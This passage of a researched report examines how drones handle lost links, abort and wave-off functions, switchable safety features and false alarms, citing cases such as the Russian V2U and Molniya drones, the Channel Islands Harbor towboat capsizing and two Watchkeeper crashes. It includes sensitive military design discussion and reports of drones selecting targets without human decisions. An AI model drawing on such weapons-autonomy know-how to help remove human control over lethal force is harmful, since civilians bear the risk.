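The same drone has a "wave-off" function that lets an operator cancel an attack and later attack the same target or another. Seapower explained that its purpose is to let the operator stop if non-combatants appear too close to the target. According to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* page, the current model keeps wave-off and adds software that detects and classifies people, vehicles, aircraft and ships.

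Wave-off depends on the link more than confirmation does, because the link has to work in both directions until the last moment. The operator needs video from the drone to see that a child has walked into view, and a command channel to abort the attack. Either can fail while the other still works. An operator who loses only the video can still abort, but has no new information on which to base the decision.

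A wave-off also takes distance. The Block 2 can sprint at 185 km/h, or about 51 m/s. If the operator takes 1.5 s to react and the command takes 0.5 s to arrive and take effect, the drone covers more than 100 m before it begins to turn away, and it then needs room to pull out of its dive. Once the drone is closer to the target than that, a wave-off cannot protect anyone who appears nearby, however good the link is. After a wave-off, the drone is still in the air with a warhead, a draining battery and perhaps nobody in contact with it.

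### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A self-destructing weapon blows itself up when a set condition is met, usually when a timer runs out. A self-deactivating weapon becomes unable to explode, for instance because the battery that powers its fuze has run flat. Both features help prevent live warheads from being left behind after the fighting, and treaties require them on some munitions. A timer or battery can trigger either one without a radio link, although an operator may also be able to order self-destruction remotely.

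Self-destruction removes the hazard at once but causes an explosion wherever the drone is. Self-deactivation causes no blast but leaves the explosive in place. People who find the drone cannot tell from the outside whether the mechanism worked, so they have to treat it as live.

### An armed drone without a link

Designers can usually find an acceptable action for an unarmed drone to take when it loses contact, but with a live warhead aboard, every option puts someone at risk, abandons the mission, or both.

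| Response to a lost link | Risk to civilians | Risk to its own side | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Low if the route avoids towns | A live warhead comes back to the crew and may reveal where they are | Abandoned, but the drone survives |
| Loiter | Rises with time, because the drone comes down wherever its power runs out | Low over enemy ground | Can resume if contact returns |
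| Land | An unexploded warhead lies where anyone may find it | Troops may later move through the area | Abandoned, and the enemy may recover the drone |
| Self-destruct | Blast and fragments hit whatever is below, but no live warhead remains | Serious just after launch, low later | Abandoned |
| Continue to a target already chosen | People may have arrived since the operator last looked | Low, unless friendly troops have reached the target | Best chance of success |
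| Choose a new target | Depends entirely on recognition software and its limits | High near the front, where both sides use similar vehicles | May hit something useful or waste the warhead |

A drone can return and land much more safely if its fuze can go back to an inert state. Russian engineers made a reconnaissance version of the V2U by replacing the warhead with extra batteries, and it lands by parachute after its mission. If the armed version landed this way, its warhead would reach the ground intact.

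The best response to a lost link also changes during the flight, so a drone with only one response will have the wrong one for part of it. Just after launch, the drone should probably stay inert and come down, because its own crew is the nearest group of people. Over an empty field on the enemy's side, self-destruction harms few people. In the last seconds before it hits a confirmed tank, continuing may well be safer than swerving towards something nobody has looked at. The section on US policy covers the US directive's requirement for lost communications.

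### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Because of jamming, both sides in Ukraine have mostly settled on having drones continue to the chosen target. The drones do this with terminal guidance, software that steers them through the last part of an attack. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, were hitting only 30 to 50 percent of their targets. For new pilots the rate could be as low as 10 percent.

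News reports have sometimes used the same words for two very different functions, holding course and terminal guidance. An autopilot may hold the drone's course after the link drops, which is enough to hit a parked vehicle but not one that drives off. Terminal guidance follows an object that the operator has marked. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s*, an early report on such drones, drew this distinction but left open whether they could do more than hold course. The Ukrainian maker VYRIY sells a simpler aid, a "cruise control" mode that keeps the drone flying through short losses of the control channel. If the link returns, the pilot can abort again. The pilot turns the mode on with one click, and from December 2025 it came as standard on all the company's drones, dev.ua reported.

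A drone can lose its link to the operator without being jammed. The Hornet, a strike drone used by Ukraine, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and the signal can disappear in a steep dive or a sharp turn, according to 24 Kanal's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый*, a Ukrainian report from August 2026. The drone's software then finishes the attack on the marked target, so the attack manoeuvre itself may leave the operator unable to abort.

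Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, wrote in a September 2026 overview that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank under AI guidance after its communications link had failed. The story probably comes from a Reuters report of 29 November 2025 by Pavlov and Hunder, in which a pilot with the call sign Mex described a recent attack on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. He said he could not have hit it without the guidance system. The report explains that such drones can keep flying towards a locked target after the pilot loses contact, but it does not say that Mex lost contact during this attack or when the attack took place. The claim that the link failed seems to come from merging his account with the general description of the technology.

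The danger that terminal guidance adds for civilians depends largely on how long the drone flies without contact. One Ukrainian package covers the last 500 metres, which takes 20 s at 25 m/s. If cars reach the place under attack at random, on average one a minute, the chance that at least one arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−20/60), or about 28 percent. Mex seems to have described marking a car from two to three kilometres out and letting the software adjust. From 2.5 km, the flight takes 100 s at the same speed, and the chance rises to about 81 percent. The operator chose the target in both cases, but in the longer flight that choice may be badly out of date if the link failed early.

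Ukrainian rules and most Ukrainian practice leave the choice of target to a person. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarising a New Scientist report, described an exception, a one-off test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones' manufacturer said two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) added that the crew had to switch the drones into a "Terminator mode", and in August 2026 still treated the story as unconfirmed. McAuliffe questions whether drones with pre-programmed instructions really selected the targets themselves. That depends on how specific the programming was. If it named an area and the software attacked whatever it found there, the software selected the targets in the sense that matters for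 abort functions, because nobody had looked at either man and decided to attack him.

### The V2U

On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published details of Russia's V2U drone and claimed that it selects its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeated the claim but cautioned that it rested on Ukrainian reports. The drone that intelligence officers examined had a small Nvidia computer and a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, so its crew could have used that network to steer it or call it off.

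Later V2U drones had no modem. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as Flash, said investigators had recovered at least three such drones, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an incident database entry, dates reports of the drones without communications to September 2025. CSIS found LTE modems in drones intercepted in June and July 2025, but no modem or other external communications in those from October and November.

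A drone with no receiver cannot be sent an abort or wave-off command, and jamming has no control signal to block. The launch is the last human decision, and the only remaining protections are those loaded beforehand. The missing radio is the best-supported finding in the reports on the V2U, because an examiner can see that it is absent. But the finding applies only to particular aircraft, since the V2U has existed both with a link and without one. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports that Beskrestnov found a Chinese mesh modem on a V2U in February 2026. Such modems relay signals from drone to drone, so crews can communicate with and control them in real time.

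The software's behaviour in flight is harder to establish. CSIS says Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, and cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route on detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. But the drones intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so a remote operator could have seen the vehicles and diverted the group. The incident is therefore weak evidence of autonomous choice. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but calls this an inference.

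The stronger evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where about six Molniya drones attacked on 6 July 2026 and one killed three civilians near a petrol station. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reported that Beskrestnov had found a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna, an arrangement he had previously seen only on the V2U. The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) presented the Ukrainian case that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and its software was to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

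The recovered drones had no antennas, officials said none of the group was transmitting, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside two of them were its Jetson Orin computers. A missing antenna does not prove autonomous targeting, since a drone can follow a pre-programmed route without a radio, as Kramer says in a passage preserved in Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. Such a drone could still have good reason to carry a powerful computer, because the module also held terrain images to compare with the camera picture for navigation, although Kramer says it would not need an Nvidia chip. The best evidence of autonomous targeting is the unencrypted code, which Ukrainian officials say listed the types of object the drone could recognise and attack. They could read it partly because some of the drones had failed to explode. Self-destruction was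 missing or had failed, which also endangered people on the ground.

The link to the three deaths is less direct. The photographed modules came from other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) noted. According to The Insider, that drone never reached a tank because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. Its intended target is therefore inferred from its programming and the other wreckage. If the inference is right, the limit on target type directed the drone at civilian propane tanks and may have worked exactly as its programmers intended.

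## Why safety functions are made switchable, and who holds the switch

Attack drones need a way to switch off collision avoidance because a drone that avoids every object can't hit its target. Reconnaissance boats and supply drones have switches too, often for reasons unrelated to the use of force. Some of these reasons only require the software to ignore one object for ten minutes, so a menu item that ends collision avoidance for the rest of the mission disables much more than necessary.

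### What the switches are for

Towing clearly shows why a safety function may need to be switched off. In June 2025 the US military was testing small drone boats whose software, when active, kept them 80 m from every other object. Katrina Manson describes the rule in her book *Project Maven*, and Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the passage. A towline is much shorter than 80 m, so a boat that obeyed the rule under tow would try to get away from the vessel pulling it. It therefore made sense to plan to tow the boats with the software off. The rule would also prevent docking, because a boat that stays 80 m from everything can't reach a quay or pass through a harbour entrance less than 160 m wide.

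Drones in formation fly closer together than collision avoidance normally allows. The SANDO planner, for instance, keeps clear of the whole region an obstacle could reach. If a neighbour 10 m away could move at 25 m/s in any direction, that region would fill the gap in 0.4 s, and the planner would have to break up the formation. If the drones share their planned routes by radio, the software can take those routes into account and collision avoidance can stay on. The case for a switch is strongest when the drones must keep radio silence, because the software can't distinguish drones in the formation from other obstacles.

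Some interceptor drones bring down other drones by ramming them. Their software has to steer at the target and should still avoid friendly interceptors chasing the same raid. Exempting only the target from collision avoidance achieves this as long as the tracker follows it correctly, but trackers can confuse objects whose paths cross, and the exemption then applies to the wrong one. Since nobody is aboard either aircraft, a designer may reasonably prefer to turn off collision avoidance altogether for the last two seconds before impact.

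Price also matters, because good obstacle sensors are a poor investment on a boat that will blow up on its first mission. Ukraine's attack boats cost close to $250,000 and people mostly steer them by remote control, whereas the US Navy wants boats that work without human command and may cost a few million dollars each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *The U.S. Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report.

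Sensors also fail, and a safety function that acts on false data can cause an accident. Spray on a camera lens may look like an obstacle and stop a boat in a shipping lane. A spoofed satellite signal may falsely indicate that a drone has crossed its geofence and make it turn round over enemy troops. An operator who can see that the way is clear has good reason to suspend the function. US policy supports this in principle. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires an ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and a safety function can be the part at fault. But jamming strong enough to disrupt the sensors may also cut the video and the command link, leaving the operator unable to suspend the function. This is a reason for the software to check its own inputs, as the F-16's ground collision system does.

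Some safety functions give away a drone's position. In August 2024 a motor yacht ran into an American research drone boat on Lake Erie. The yacht's AIS equipment was off, as the rules allow for a boat of that size, but would have shown the drone's position and movements if switched on, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. An enemy with a receiver could see the same information. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, also criticised the drone's low profile and concluded that its fibreglass construction probably returned little radar signal. A navy might want both features because they make a drone harder to detect. A warship's crew therefore has a strong reason to stop a drone boat from transmitting but no comparable reason to stop it from receiving, and a well-designed switch lets them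 turn off transmission alone.

Testers also need switches, because they may have to turn off one safety function to test another. L3Harris' *ASView Control System*, a product page for software that steers drone boats, lists route planning that takes account of the international collision rules, an emergency stop, and an AIS-based last response that disengages the propulsion. If the planner works, the boat should rarely get close enough to another vessel to trigger the last response. To test the last response, testers have to turn off the planner's avoidance and let the boat get too close to another vessel on a closed range. This is perhaps the best reason for a switch, but it applies only during the test, and a test setting left in the fleet's software would be dangerous.

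### How many manoeuvres are needed

Crews also switch off functions that react too often. Even an accurate system can do this, as these invented figures show. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a real conflict, meaning the drone will hit something unless it manoeuvres. Collision avoidance reacts to 99 percent of these conflicts and, wrongly, to 2 percent of all other encounters. Over 100,000 encounters, the totals are as follows:

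| Type of encounter | Number | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 100 | 99 |
| No conflict | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,097 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 manoeuvres, about 5 percent, are needed. A crew whose drone has 20 encounters a day sees a needless manoeuvre every two or three days and a useful one about every seven weeks.

Better detection would barely raise the share of manoeuvres that are useful, because catching all 100 conflicts would add only one useful manoeuvre. Cutting wrong reactions from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would raise the share to about a third, but a system that reacts less readily usually misses more real conflicts. The share depends just as much on the surroundings. In a crowded harbour where one encounter in 100 is a real conflict, about a third of the original system's manoeuvres would be useful. The same drone could therefore seem much more dependable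 in port than on the open sea.

On these figures, a crew that switches the function off avoids 1,998 needless manoeuvres but suffers 99 more collisions, so switching it off makes sense only if a collision is less than about 20 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. That may well be true for a cheap drone on an urgent mission, where a needless manoeuvre can lose the target. But a crew will tend to count the loss of its own drone and leave out the damage to whatever it hits, such as a fishing boat.

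### What people do about false alarms

Hospital alarms are a real case with similar proportions. Between 80 and 99 percent of them are false or clinically insignificant, according to studies cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, and staff respond by disabling, silencing or ignoring them. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. But *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, counted 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. Some of the studies described staff who deliberately disabled alarms after earlier exhaustion.

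Designers cause much of this themselves. They understandably set thresholds low so that the system misses as few dangerous events as possible, but most of the resulting alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how operators then trust the system less, respond more slowly and become less inclined to respond at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon.

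*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, in which there is no emergency, from nuisance alarms, which come from a system that takes no account of the context. A drone boat that reacts to a patch of glare has a false alarm, while one that reacts to its own towboat has a nuisance alarm, because the towboat is there. Better sensors would help with the glare but not the towboat, because the software needs the information that the boat is under tow, and at present a person usually has to supply it.

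The evidence that false alarms always make people ignore warnings is weaker than the hospital figures suggest. In the experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, adding false alarms seemed to make drivers less likely to follow warnings. But participants ignored warnings whether reliability was high or low, and some earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found a benefit, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

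Cars provide the best evidence on switches themselves, because researchers can check how owners have set them. Many drivers used to turn off lane-departure alerts because they found them annoying. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked nearly 2,400 vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington and found these systems on in 87 percent, according to its *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*. An earlier study had found them on in only 51 percent. The institute described the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying", as AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* reported. Since both things changed at once, the survey can't show which mattered more.

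Other results from the institute suggest that each plays a part. Speed warnings that only appear on a screen were on in 70 percent of vehicles, compared with 14 percent for audible ones. In an earlier survey, described in IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, drivers could turn off most lane systems with one button. Turning off the Volvo XC90's active lane keeping took several menu steps, and it was on in 86 percent of the cars. But this is only one model, and its buyers may care more about safety than most.

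None of these studies looked at drone crews. The car figures may be too optimistic for drones, because a driver who turns off a warning risks their own life, whereas a drone crew sits some way from the collision. A drone's safety function also takes over the steering rather than just sounding a warning, and needless interventions are probably harder to put up with than needless warnings.

### Eight choices about a switch

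No common standard sets out how a collision-avoidance switch should work on drone boats in American waters. The NTSB found that there were no industry-wide standards for visibility, collision avoidance or navigational safety at the time of the Lake Erie collision, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). In October 2026 it recommended that the Coast Guard write some. Until there are standards, makers and operators decide how the switch works, and eight of their choices matter most.

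The default is the setting a drone uses unless someone changes it. Collision avoidance should normally be on by default, to protect a crew that forgets to set it. Having it off by default makes some sense on a drone built for ramming, because the crew might otherwise forget to disable it and the attack would fail. For software that can start an engine by itself, off is the cautious default in harbour. A reviewer should ask which setting does less harm if everyone forgets about it.

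The next choice is who sets the safety function. A factory setting is the same in every drone, and engineers can test it thoroughly, but they don't know where the drone will fly. A unit preparing a mission may know, for example, that a convoy will cross the area at noon, and a commander can take responsibility for the setting. The operator knows what is happening now but may be tired, under fire and eager to finish the mission. It seems sensible to set anything that should never vary, such as a minimum arming distance, at the factory, let the unit set geofence coordinates, and let the operator suspend safety functions only briefly.

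Designers then decide whether anyone can change the setting while the drone is moving. Locking it at launch prevents an operator from changing it by mistake mid-mission, and an enemy who breaks into the link can't change it either. But operators may need to change it if a sensor fails or jamming starts after launch. One compromise would let them switch a function on at any time but off only before launch. Switching a function on mid-mission can also be dangerous, for example if a boat under tow suddenly starts keeping its distance from the vessel towing it.

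Requiring two people to agree to switch off a safety function guards against slips and one person's poor judgement. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide applies a similar idea to firing by requiring two independent messages. Two-person control takes longer, and the second person adds nothing if they confirm whatever the first one asks for. It suits a change made at a workbench the day before, but a two-soldier team in a trench, with one of them watching for enemy drones, will probably not manage it. A unit can also require two people to switch collision avoidance off and only one to restore it.

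Operators can send a software command to a drone far out at sea, but they can also send it to the wrong drone. A physical control, such as a key or a guarded button, works only for someone standing beside the vehicle, which is why engineers added one to the US boats after a mistaken remote command led to an accident in a Californian harbour in 2025. However, nobody can use it after launch. It helps against an intruder on the network but gives little protection against the drone's own crew. For weapons, the US directive also calls for anti-tamper mechanisms that match the harm an unauthorised person could do.

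Switching a safety function back on automatically protects against people forgetting to restore it. The designer can tie the return to a timer or to an event. A timer is simple, but if a tow takes twelve minutes and the suspension lasts ten, the function comes back with the line still attached. An event such as the release of the towline is a better trigger if the drone can detect it reliably. One-way attack drones need automatic return more than most, because after a wave-off the drone is flying again and should avoid obstacles. The car surveys offer no guidance on automatic return. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) covered only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

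The operator also needs a display of the current state, and for weapons the directive requires "transparent feedback on system status". People near the drone, such as a towboat captain, need to know its mode too but can't see the operator's screen, so the drone itself should show it, perhaps with a light on the hull. The light would also help an enemy at night, so the crew must be able to turn it off, which adds another setting to check.

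The last choice is whether the drone keeps a log that nobody can alter, recording who changed what and when. Investigators and designers both need it. If 40 crews out of 50 switch off the same function in their first week, the fault probably lies in the function. But logs are easy to lose. A one-way drone destroys its own, so the control station has to keep a copy. On Lake Erie, the research boat's cameras and video recording were off at the time of the collision. An enemy who captures a drone may also learn from its log where the crew was, which is an argument for encrypting the log or keeping launch positions out of it.

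### Limits that the manufacturer holds

A manufacturer can also keep the switch for itself. The best-known example is DJI, the Chinese market leader in consumer drones. From 2013 it voluntarily built geofences into its drones to keep them away from airports, and later from other places. Under the version announced in 2015, drones would not enter or take off in sensitive locations by default, but users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some of them (Fortune, 2015).

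DJI gave up most of this control in the United States on 13 January 2025. Its old no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app warns the pilot but no longer stops the flight (DJI, 2025). DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024. In a follow-up post, it argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never made geofencing compulsory. It also said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but the post included no data to support this.

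DJI's practical complaints are stronger. A pilot could get instant approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly near an airport and still have to wait for someone at DJI to review an unlocking request by hand. Police and fire services faced the same wait. A state government page, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, gives agencies a model letter to send to DJI on their own letterhead. DJI's zones also didn't always match the official ones. According to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie*, this sometimes stopped people in Europe from taking off outside any officially restricted area, and since January 2026 DJI drones with an official European class marking have used only official maps.

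Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reported that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. The effect is likely to be largest among pilots who know least about the rules. DJI replied that Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast a kind of licence plate, now lets the authorities find offenders. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* questions this, because some Remote ID technology has technical limits and many owners of older drones probably don't comply. Remote ID also identifies offenders after they have broken the rules, whereas a block prevents the flight.

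A week before DJI lifted the block, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting fires in Los Angeles. Engadget linked the change to this collision, but the change came later, so it can't have been the cause. If anything, the collision is evidence against geofencing, which had not kept that drone away.

Armed forces have different reasons to dislike limits that the manufacturer controls. They can't wait for a company to review a request, and the company may be in a country that sells to the other side. Combatants have removed manufacturers' limits from commercial drones, so a reviewer can't assume that a captured or donated drone still has them. But a tired operator can't turn these limits off by accident, which is an advantage over limits that the user controls.

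The manufacturer can also remove the protection. A safety assessment written in 2024 might have relied on DJI's block on flights around an airport, and a year later an app update replaced the block with a message. Anyone who approves a drone because of a limit set by its manufacturer should find out whether the manufacturer can change that limit remotely and whether it has to tell anyone first. The same question arises with companies that restrict what armed forces may do with their AI software. The section on US policy covers the White House memorandum on such restrictions.

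## Accidents in which a safety function was off or wrongly set

Investigators and journalists have linked a disabled or overridden safety function to at least four drone accidents. Two involved boats in the United States, and two involved the same type of British reconnaissance aircraft. The evidence is strongest for the aircraft, because military inquiries could use recorded flight data. Much of the detail about one of the boats comes from a journalist's book.

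### Baltimore, August 2024

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous boat on a test run in Baltimore struck a rowing boat, whose occupant had jumped clear. The autonomous boat's anti-collision system was off. Its operator was Maritime Applied Physics Corporation, a local naval engineering company, according to The Baltimore Banner. The company is now called BlackSea Technologies. It makes a 16-foot drone boat for the US Navy, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* (2025). It therefore very probably built the boat in the accident, though the matching length doesn't prove that the boat was a GARC.

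The US Coast Guard's findings, published in January 2026, named five contributing factors, so no single setting explains the accident. A boat without collision avoidance can still be safe if, for example, someone follows it in a chase boat with a stop control or keeps other traffic out of the test area. A proper lookout would also help, and the rules of navigation, covered in the section on existing law, call for one. Whatever the test crew had arranged didn't keep the boat away from the rower. The last safeguard was a member of the public who saw the danger in time. Rowers usually face backwards, so one heading towards the boat might not have seen it.

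Testing can justify switching collision avoidance off, but only on a closed range, and the water was not closed because a rower was on it. It is uncertain how much the anti-collision system would have helped, because a rowing boat sits low, seldom broadcasts its position and gives a weak radar return. Even a working system might have detected it late.

### Channel Islands Harbor, June 2025

On 23 June 2025, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a marina in Ventura County, California, for a Navy test. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy software was off. An interlock was supposed to keep each drone from entering autonomous mode until it was well out to sea.

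The passage of Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* that Isegoria reprinted gives the fullest account. An operator on the dock sent one drone a message by mistake that released its interlock. The autonomy software came on, including a rule that the drone must stay 80 m from every other object. The drone sped off with the towline still attached, alternately accelerating and slowing, and swung back and forth across the front of the towboat. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned and sped toward the towboat. Another captain steered his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked him up. The incident lasted about three minutes.

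The interlock was off when it should have been on, and the 80 m rule was on when the drone couldn't obey it. Pulling harder couldn't help unless it broke the towline. Once the drone was off to one side, the line pulled the towboat sideways, which can easily roll a small boat over. Tug crews call this girting. The marina may explain the changes of speed, since there was probably something within 80 m in most directions. The rule should have kept the drone away from the towboat, so it doesn't explain why the drone came back. Manson writes that the reason remains unclear.

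It is also unclear why one mistaken message was enough. An interlock only permits a mode, and something still has to select it. Manson says that autonomy mode had "somehow" turned on. Perhaps the software was already set to start and only the interlock prevented it, or perhaps the same message released the interlock and selected the mode. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide requires two independent messages before a weapon fires, but this drone was unarmed, and the rule doesn't cover starting an engine.

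The captain of the towboat had no way to take control of the drone or stop it. L3Harris, whose software was running the drone, lists an emergency stop as a feature of its boat-control product, but neither Manson nor DefenseScoop mentions anyone using one. Putting the engine in neutral is a weak safeguard because software can put it back into gear. Cutting the power by hand before the tow would have been a stronger safeguard, but someone would then have had to climb aboard at sea to restore it.

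Accounts of the cause differ. The Navy command responsible told DefenseScoop, which first reported the accident, that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. Manson says a person sent it, and L3Harris told her that the operator did not work for the company. A Reuters story of August 2025, carried by TRT World, quoted an anonymous source who blamed a mixture of human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software added to it. Both explanations could be true, since an operator can send the wrong message and the software can then handle it badly. A better switch would solve the problem if the operator's slip was the only cause, but if the two sets of software no longer had correct information about each other's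 state, it would remove only one way of triggering the fault.

The captain declined medical attention. The Navy ended the test early and stopped all activity for a safety review. Engineers then fitted a physical button that blocks accidental remote commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Manson adds that rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. A Lawfare review praised her book, finding it hard to understand how she had obtained so much information, which also means that readers can't easily check her account.

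### Watchkeeper, October 2014

Watchkeeper is a British Army reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of nearly 11 m and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Its crew can send it commands but cannot move its flight controls directly, and it lands itself. During the approach, its computer checks many conditions. If any of them goes outside its limits, the computer aborts the landing and the drone climbs away to try again.

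The crew can suspend many of these aborts one at a time, or select Master Override, which suspends all of them except the crew's own abort button. *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the Defence Safety Authority's report on a later crash, explains that Master Override is meant for cases in which another landing attempt would put lives at greater risk. One example is a drone losing power over a village.

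The computer also has to detect when the drone has landed. The earlier Hermes 450 drone had a mechanical switch on its landing gear, but some of these switches had failed, and the makers expected rough airstrips to damage them. Watchkeeper's software instead infers a touchdown from the aircraft's motion. The aircraft jolts upward when the main wheels hit the ground, and its nose drops as the front wheel comes down. Turbulence can occasionally produce a similar motion, so the software normally checks for a touchdown only when the laser altimeters show less than 1 m. Once it registers a landing, it uses the tail to push the nose down, which gives the front wheel enough grip to steer but puts the drone into a dive if it is still in the air.

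| On the approach | Normal landing | With Master Override |
|---|---|---|
| The drone strays too far from its descent path | It climbs away | It carries on |
| The laser altimeters fail or disagree late in the approach | It climbs away | It carries on, ignores both altimeters and starts looking for a touchdown at 20 m |
| The laser altimeters work | It starts looking for a touchdown at 1 m | The same |
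| The crew press the abort button | It climbs away | The same |

On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems, which makes the Watchkeeper drone, was operating one on a training flight from West Wales Airport, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. They ended the flight after 90 minutes because thunderstorms were approaching. According to the inquiry, as quoted by FlightGlobal, they worried that a wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and that the computer would abort the landing because of the difference in height readings. They first selected the override for that abort, and then Master Override.

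In turbulence close to the runway, the computer wrongly registered a touchdown. The drone pitched sharply nose down at 10 to 15 feet and hit the ground. The software indicated to the crew that the drone had landed. They learned of the accident when someone called "crash" on the control tower's frequency, and by the time they tried to cut the engine, they had lost the data link.

The crew had a definite reason for each override, and little harm would have followed if the overrides had only prevented an unnecessary second approach. But Master Override also changed how the drone detected the ground. Normally, an altimeter problem ends the landing, so the 20 m setting is never used. With the aborts suspended, the landing continues, and the software starts checking for the ground much earlier to allow for errors in the GPS height. IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone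 crashed due to computer glitch* reported that the computer sensed the false touchdown at about 20 m, which fits this explanation.

The drone approaches at about 55 knots (28 m/s), descending at 3 degrees until it is 7 m up and at 1.5 degrees from there. By a rough calculation, it takes about 18 seconds to descend the last 20 m, but only a little over a second to descend the last metre. If the software checks for touchdown throughout the last 20 m instead of only the last metre, turbulence has about 13 times as long to cause a false detection. The crew chose to give up the aborts, but probably did not know that they were also giving up most of this other protection.

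The inquiry concluded that the crew had not caused the accident and that the manufacturer had given too little information about the override, according to IBTimes UK. The manual abort still worked, but the crew would have had only a second or two to notice the problem, and their screens showed a normal landing. Nobody was hurt, and the Ministry of Defence wrote off the aircraft. The inquiry said that the computer had functioned "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, instead called its logic "not fit for purpose".

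### The second Watchkeeper crash

The Army resumed flying Watchkeepers from Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, in March 2015. By then safety officials had assessed the risk and the regulator had issued formal safety advice. In June 2015 Thales, the lead manufacturer, wrote a technical note on possible modifications. On 2 November 2015 a second Watchkeeper crashed in much the same way.

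This flight took place in fog. During the return, the ground radar that normally guides landings stopped working, so the drone had to rely on GPS. Cloud beneath the aircraft could cause false warnings that the ground was too close, so the crew selected an override to guard against them. The software had two overrides, "ground proximity" and "altitude deviation", whose functions were swapped, which the Defence Safety Authority lists as a known problem. The crew's reference cards in effect allowed for the swap by telling them to select altitude deviation.

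The drone aborted two approaches by itself. For the third, the crew selected Master Override. At 23 feet (about 7 m), the tail moved as it would after a landing, and the drone struck the runway about 35 degrees nose down, just over 100 m short of its planned touchdown point. It slid for about 120 m. Nobody was hurt, but the drone was beyond economical repair.

The crew had enough fuel to delay landing. The drone had taken off with about 79 kg and burned roughly 6 kg an hour, so after less than five hours in the air it could have flown for about seven more and still landed with its minimum reserve. The fog might not have cleared in that time, because the latest forecast was for it to last, but the crew could have asked the manufacturer why the drone kept aborting. The inquiry panel, reporting to the Defence Safety Authority (2016), noted that the RAF's Reaper crews routinely seek that kind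 of advice. The panel called the choice of Master Override premature and found no formal attempt to weigh the risk.

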